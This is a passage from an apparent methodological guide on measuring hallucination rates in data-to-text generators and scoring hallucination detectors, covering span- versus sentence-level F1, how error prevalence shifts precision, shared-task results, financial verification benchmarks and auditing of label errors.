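A model's score in one domain is weak evidence of its score in another. GPT-4.1 had errors in 11% of its Wikidata descriptions and 57% of its phone descriptions, and Qwen3-32B did better than GPT-4.1 on phones but worse on the other four tasks. Error rates also vary within a domain. Most of the captioning models in *HalDec-Bench* made more errors on illustrations and images with text than on buildings and scenery. All the models made fewer errors in the first sentence of a caption, which usually gives a general overview, than in later sentences, so a rate measured on long captions would probably overstate the rate for one-sentence captions.

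Even on similar tests, the same model can score differently. In the pilot study for ChartInsighter, four models including GPT-4 averaged 0.18 errors per sentence. On the main set of charts, GPT-4 alone averaged 0.48. GPT-4 may have scored higher because it was the worst of the four, but the charts and the annotators had also changed.

A score from a single prompt may not hold for other prompts. Saito and colleagues chose at random among five instructions, one of which asked the model to describe only what it could determine confidently. Their rates are averages over several reasonable prompts, so they depend less on the wording of any one. A benchmark builder can do the same and also report the rate for each prompt. If a generator's rates differ across prompts by more than the gap between two generators, the ranking depends on the prompt.

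Most generators can also write a different text each time they receive the same table. The cross-domain study used a setting that always picks the most likely next token, so its open models should give nearly the same text each time. The study therefore provides little evidence of how much the error rate would vary under the more random settings many products use. A builder can measure this variation by generating several texts from each table and comparing the error rates across runs.

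Adding charts helps more than adding runs, though. Five runs on the 75 charts would produce 4,500 sentences. Treating them as independent would give a margin of error of 0.6 points, but *GYROval* warns against pooling repeated answers like this. With the same correlation of 0.1 among all 60 sentences about a chart, the margin is 1.7 points, only slightly better than the 2.1 points from a single run. A single run on 150 charts would reduce the margin to 1.5 points with only 1,800 sentences.

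## Scoring the tools that detect errors

A benchmark builder can also use the labelled sentences to test detectors. The detector receives each text with its source data but without the labels, and either classifies each sentence as correct or incorrect or marks specific words as wrong. The builder compares this output with the labels and calculates precision, recall and F1. The same detector can get very different scores depending on the unit of scoring and on how common errors are in the benchmark.

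### Sentence scores and span scores

At sentence level, a flag is correct if the sentence contains any error. At span level, the detector also has to mark the right words. Huang and Lane divide each text into tokens. They set $y_i = 1$ if token $i$ overlaps a span that the annotators marked, and $\hat{y}_i = 1$ if it overlaps a span that the detector marked. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i y_i \hat{y}_i}{\sum_i \hat{y}_i}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i y_i \hat{y}_i}{\sum_i y_i}$$

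In sentence 6 of the passenger example, "South declined slightly because of roadworks," a detector should mark "because of roadworks" as the error. Suppose three detectors each mark a different span, and each word counts as one token.

| Words the detector marks | Span precision | Span recall | Span F1 | Sentence flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "roadworks" | 1/1 | 1/3 | 0.50 | Correct |
| The whole sentence | 3/6 | 3/3 | 0.67 | Correct |
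| "declined slightly" | 0/2 | 0/3 | 0 | Correct |

All three get full credit at sentence level, although the third marked the true part. At span level, marking the whole sentence scores higher than marking the one word that matters most. Real detectors' spans often differ in length from annotators' spans. When GPT-5-mini marked too much in Huang and Lane's tests, its spans were on average 23 words longer than the annotators'. A builder who has span labels should report both sentence-level and span-level scores.

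A useless detector can score well when it only has to judge whole texts. Niu and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo check the business descriptions in RAGTruth. Its F1 was 78.3% for deciding whether a text contained an error, but 28.2% for marking which characters were wrong. The 78.3% came from a recall of 100% and a precision of 64.3%. A program that flagged every text would do about as well, since 68.6% of the descriptions in the full data set contain an error.

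### How the error rate changes F1

Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated sentences and wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones. The table shows its results on 2,000 sentences at four hallucination rates, next to the F1 of a program that flags everything.

| Share hallucinated | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800 of 1,000 | 50 | 94% | 0.86 | 0.67 |
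| 20% | 320 of 400 | 80 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 80 of 100 | 95 | 46% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 16 of 20 | 99 | 14% | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The detector is equally good in every row. When errors are rare, though, there are many more faithful sentences to flag by mistake, and at an error rate of 5% fewer than half of its flags are right. If $\pi$ is the share of hallucinated sentences, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of faithful sentences flagged, then

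$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies this formula to detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, one detector would have a precision of 57%, and another, with 9.4 times its false-alarm rate, would have a precision of 13%.

A benchmark with equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated sentences can therefore favour the wrong detector. A more cautious detector that catches 60% of errors and flags 1% of faithful sentences has an F1 of 0.75 on balanced data, well below the first detector's 0.86. When 5% of sentences contain errors, the cautious detector's F1 is 0.67 and the first detector's is 0.58.

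Balanced benchmarks are still useful because they contain enough errors to measure recall without annotating a large number of sentences. Their builders should publish each tool's recall and false-alarm rate, so that users can calculate precision and F1 for the error rate in their own data. The calculation assumes that the benchmark's errors and faithful sentences resemble those in real use, which is doubtful if the errors were planted.

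Some detectors return a score instead of a yes or no, so a builder can measure them across all thresholds. One measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, for which the chance level equals the error rate. In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), a detector had to find the tokens at which hallucinations begin, which were 2.4% of the total. Its area of 0.362 was 15 times the chance level, but the same area would be below chance on a balanced test, where chance is 0.5. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out that the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate, doesn't depend on the error rate in this way. It can therefore be high even when most flags are wrong.

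### The 2021 shared task

In 2021, Thomson and Reiter organised a shared task, in which several research teams work on the same problem. It used the 90 annotated basketball stories described earlier. The teams received 60 stories for training, and the organisers kept 30, with 622 errors, for the test. Entrants had to give the position and category of each error. *Generation Challenges* describes four entries:

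- **Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University** turned the game data into simple sentences, selected those most similar to each generated sentence, and had a trained language model look for errors.
- **Laval University** used rules, table lookups and classifiers to highlight suspected errors, and one person then annotated the story. The organisers also scored the highlights alone.
- **The National Institute of Japanese Literature (NIJL)** used rules for names and words and a classifier for numbers. Its program also read a human-written report on the game.
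- **Eurecom** turned claims, mostly numerical ones, into queries on the game data.

The table gives recall and then precision, in per cent.

| Error type | Laval, with a person | Charles and Pompeu Fabra | NIJL | Laval, automatic | Eurecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 92 / 94 | 75 / 85 | 36 / 97 | 59 / 79 | 0 / – |
| Number | 86 / 88 | 78 / 75 | 70 / 42 | 44 / 35 | 21 / 33 |
| Word | 68 / 73 | 51 / 48 | 35 / 30 | 36 / 14 | 1 / 10 |
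| Context | 75 / 40 | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – |
| Not checkable | 24 / 39 | 0 / – | 0 / – | 50 / 19 | 0 / – |
| Other | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – |
| All | 84 / 88 | 69 / 76 | 52 / 49 | 50 / 33 | 8 / 31 |

Nobody found any errors in the "other" category, which had a single example in the training stories. No automatic entry found a context error, such as a sentence implying that a player belongs to the wrong team. The best automatic entry could not find them because it checked each sentence separately. Laval's annotator, who worked with highlighted text, found 84% of all errors. Individual annotators in Thomson and colleagues' study found about as many without highlighting, so the highlights probably saved time more than they improved accuracy.

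All the automatic entries missed the same 84 errors. Of these, 27 were simple, such as giving one player another's statistics. Another 26 were comparisons between teams, including a claim that the Nets were "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". Fourteen involved the phrase "only other", as in the only other player to reach double figures. Checking such a claim requires looking at the whole team and the preceding text. Eleven required data from other games to detect, and six described groups of players. Word, context and not-checkable errors made up 45% of the missed errors, compared with 30% of all errors.

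Together, the automatic entries found 538 errors (86%), while the best one alone found 69%. Combining them would also have combined their false alarms. The best entry's precision of 76% is partly due to the stories having about 21 errors each. The same false-alarm rate would give a much lower precision on texts by a good current generator, which would have fewer errors.

### Inside and outside the training data

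SHAM-Bench, from October 2026, includes 900 data-to-text examples, all from RAGTruth. Huang and Lane tested seven detectors on them.

| Detector | Training data | Span F1 | Sentence F1 | Sentence precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues' Llama 2 13B | RAGTruth | 0.654 | 0.752 | 0.78 / 0.75 |
| LettuceDetect | RAGTruth | 0.614 | 0.717 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| GPT-5-mini with a prompt | None for this task | 0.528 | 0.635 | 0.58 / 0.77 |
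| MiniCheck | Synthetic claims and documents | – | 0.492 | 0.43 / 0.67 |
| AlignScore | 15 language data sets | – | 0.290 | 0.25 / 0.43 |
| FAVA | Wikipedia passages with planted errors | 0.243 | 0.268 | 0.28 / 0.27 |
| PsiloQA | Answers to questions about Wikipedia | 0.089 | 0.214 | 0.13 / 0.64 |

The two leading detectors were trained on other examples from RAGTruth, and they lose their lead outside that dataset. The Llama detector had a span F1 of 0.835 on RAGTruth's news summaries but 0.323 on summaries from another collection, FaithBench. GPT-5-mini had the best average sentence F1 across the benchmark's six tasks, at 0.691, compared with 0.638 for each of the RAGTruth detectors. However, its span F1 on data-to-text fell from 0.528 to 0.321 when it answered without reasoning first.

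Huang and Lane attribute part of the gap to the error rate in the training data. In PsiloQA's training set, 96% of examples contain hallucinations, and the detector learned to flag nearly everything. As a result, it had a span recall of 0.58 and a precision of 0.05 on data-to-text, where annotators marked only 4% of words. AlignScore probably did badly because its training data included no structured records, so it treated correct sentences about them as unsupported.

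A detector trained on RAGTruth also learns the dataset's labelling rules, including one that counts "no Wi-Fi" as an error when the Wi-Fi field is empty. Huang and Lane's prompt doesn't mention empty fields, so GPT-5-mini wasn't given this rule. Training can also teach a detector to recognise the task instead of the error. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns of this because errors are much more common in RAGTruth's data-to-text examples than in its other tasks. A detector could therefore score higher on RAGTruth simply by flagging business descriptions more often.

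The averaging method also affects the scores. Huang and Lane calculate F1 for each text and then average the results. A text without errors apparently scores 1 if the detector marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. Nearly a third of RAGTruth's business descriptions have no errors, so a program that never marked a word would get a span F1 of about 0.3, more than three times PsiloQA's. Benchmark builders should publish the scores of a program that marks everything and one that marks nothing alongside those of the real detectors.

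These results provide little evidence of how well the tools detect errors in claims about trends. RAGTruth's business records mostly describe amenities, so the texts generated from them contain few numbers and hardly any claims about change over time.

### Small numerical errors

The best evidence on numerical claims comes from finance. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a detector that splits an answer into single claims and sorts them into six types, each with its own check. For a calculated figure such as a profit margin, it chooses one of 47 formulas, finds the inputs in the company's tables and recalculates the figure, allowing a difference of up to 0.5%.

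The FinGround detector was trained on GPT-4o's labels for mostly financial questions. Its F1 was 95.6% on facts about people and companies, 90.2% on calculated figures, 89.7% on comparisons and 88.1% on stated values. SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers from the same model, scored between 68% and 72% on the three numerical types. On answers from Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 instead of GPT models, FinGround's F1 fell by 5.2 points on comparisons but only 1.8 on calculated figures. Guo, Wu and Yiu attribute this to wording, because generators phrase comparisons differently but the arithmetic stays the same.

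Small errors were harder to find. Recall was 90.2% overall but 71.4% on 50 claims whose wrong value was within 5% of the right one. A generator that gave North's June or July figure for August would make this kind of error. With 50 claims, the 95% margin of error on the lower figure is about 12 or 13 points.

Adding tolerance thresholds caught 89% of these near misses but raised the false-alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points. In the earlier example of 2,000 sentences with 100 errors, the thresholds would add about 158 false alarms and find only about 18 more errors, even if every error were a near miss. The extra false alarms may be acceptable for a company's published accounts, but rarely for a weather report.

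Hedged language such as "approximately" and "roughly" caused 52% of the detector's false alarms. Another 31% involved restated figures, where the documents contained both an old and a new value. A benchmark builder can avoid some of the false alarms from hedging by giving the detector the same tolerance rule as the annotators. Otherwise the test partly measures whether the detector's tolerance happens to match theirs.

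### What a score on FinVerBench measures

Panda's FinVerBench, which tests whether models can tell if a company's accounts contain an inconsistency, shows that F1 can be badly misleading. The full collection has 1,985 sets of accounts, of which only 43 are correct, so a program that flagged everything would be 97.8% accurate. Panda therefore tested the models on a smaller sample in which 59% of the sets had errors. The last column below gives F1 recalculated for an error rate of 5%.

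| Detector | Recall | Correct accounts flagged | F1 in the test | F1 at a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models that flagged everything | 100% | 100% | 74% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% | 76% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% | 61% | 18% |
| Program with 15 fixed rules | 52% | 0% | 68% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with rounded figures | 79% | 0% | 88% | 88% |

In the test, flagging everything scores higher than the rule-based program, which never raised a false alarm. At a 5% error rate, the program scores far higher. Claude's result is less certain than it looks, because 43 correct sets are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 8.2%, which would make its F1 in the last column 47%.

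Panda argues that the test mostly measured calibration, his term for leaving correct accounts unflagged. He says that many models could find errors but few were calibrated in this sense. When he extended the rule-based program from 15 checks to 30, it caught every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts, because the simplified accounts leave out items that the extra checks need.

Panda also questions whether the test measures what it is supposed to. In 119 cases, the planted error was in a line that the model never saw. He relabelled these "not enough information" and excluded them from the scores. The unrounded figures and the checklist in the prompt, described earlier, add to his doubts. He wrote a second prompt warning that the accounts might be incomplete but did not run it across the models, so he presents the results as a diagnosis and not a ranking. The results also don't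 carry over between versions of a model. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of the correct accounts, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged all of them.

### When the detector is right and the label is wrong

When a detector finds an error that the annotators overlooked, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm. Suppose the annotators missed 20 of the 100 errors in the 2,000 sentences. The detector that catches 80% of errors would find 64 of the labelled ones and 16 of the missed ones. Its measured precision would be 64/175, or 37%, instead of 46%. Even a perfect detector would have an F1 of only 0.89, so differences between very good detectors would mean little.

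RAGTruth probably has many such gaps. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's labels with a refined version and finds 1,546 cases that differ. In 676, the original annotators had marked nothing. Of the 3,540 added spans, 900 are errors of number or logic. In one, the source gives 100 ill people (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the generated text has "100 passengers and 5 crew". But a larger number of the added spans, 1,367, are generalisations that go beyond the source, and a lenient annotator might accept some of those.

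Language models can't settle such cases by themselves. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), three models judged 176 answers in which RAGTruth's annotators had found no hallucinations. The models flagged 74%, 78% and 98% of these answers as hallucinated. According to the study, the data aren't enough to tell whether the annotators missed errors or the models were too strict.

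Annotators also mark correct text as wrong, which lowers a detector's measured recall. GPT-5-mini missed 2,524 of the 10,066 annotated spans in SHAM-Bench entirely. Huang and Lane used GPT-5.4 to classify these misses, and it attributed 64% to labeling errors. Excluding those spans would raise recall from 75% to 89%. The higher figure is probably an overestimate, because nobody checked GPT-5.4's classifications and it may overlook the same errors as GPT-5-mini, which is from the same model family.

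### Auditing the disagreements

A builder can correct the labels with the following procedure.

1. **Collect the disagreements.** Run several different detectors and list every sentence where at least one of them disagrees with the label.
2. **Add some agreements.** Include a random sample of sentences on which the detectors and the label agree, so that reviewers can't assume there is a mistake. The sample also shows how many errors everyone missed.
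3. **Review blind.** Two people judge each sentence from the source data under the written rules. They should not see the label or know which detector flagged the sentence.
4. **Add reviewers where they differ.** In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), trained annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two agreed. If the first two disagreed, the project raised the total number of annotators for that sentence to four or six.
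5. **Rescore every detector.** Mark unresolved cases as borderline, correct the other labels, and publish the scores under both the old and the new labels.

If there are too many disagreements to review them all, a random sample is enough. The detector in the example has 111 apparent false alarms. If reviewers check 50 of them at random and find that 7 are real errors, then about 16 of the 111 are, and the detector's estimated precision rises from 37% to 46%.

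Checking only one detector's output by hand would give it an unfair advantage, because the unlabeled errors it found would count as correct while those found by other detectors would still count as false alarms. *OpeNLGauge* (2025) avoids this by having five experts judge the spans that three systems marked in the same 40 basketball texts. This method can measure precision without a complete set of labels, but it can't measure recall because nobody looks for errors that all three systems missed.

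### Scores by claim type

An overall score can hide a detector's weakness on trends. Recall by type is easy to calculate because each labelled error has a category. Precision by type is harder because a false alarm has no error category, so annotators also have to record the kind of claim in faithful sentences. The table divides the example's 2,000 sentences into invented groups and assumes that each sentence contains one claim and is labelled correctly.

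| Kind of claim | Errors found | Recall | Faithful sentences flagged | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied value | 20 of 20 | 100% | 9 of 900 | 1% | 69% |
| Derived value or comparison | 27 of 30 | 90% | 20 of 500 | 4% | 57% |
| Trend | 18 of 35 | 51% | 60 of 400 | 15% | 23% |
| Name, cause or other | 15 of 15 | 100% | 6 of 100 | 6% | 71% |
| All | 80 of 100 | 80% | 95 of 1,900 | 5% | 46% |

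This detector is useful for checking copied values, but it misses half of the trend errors, and three-quarters of its flags on trends are wrong. With only 35 trend errors, the margin of error for recall is about 17 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 10 points requires about 100 trend errors. If natural errors are too scarce, a builder can plant more, provided they report results for natural and planted errors separately.
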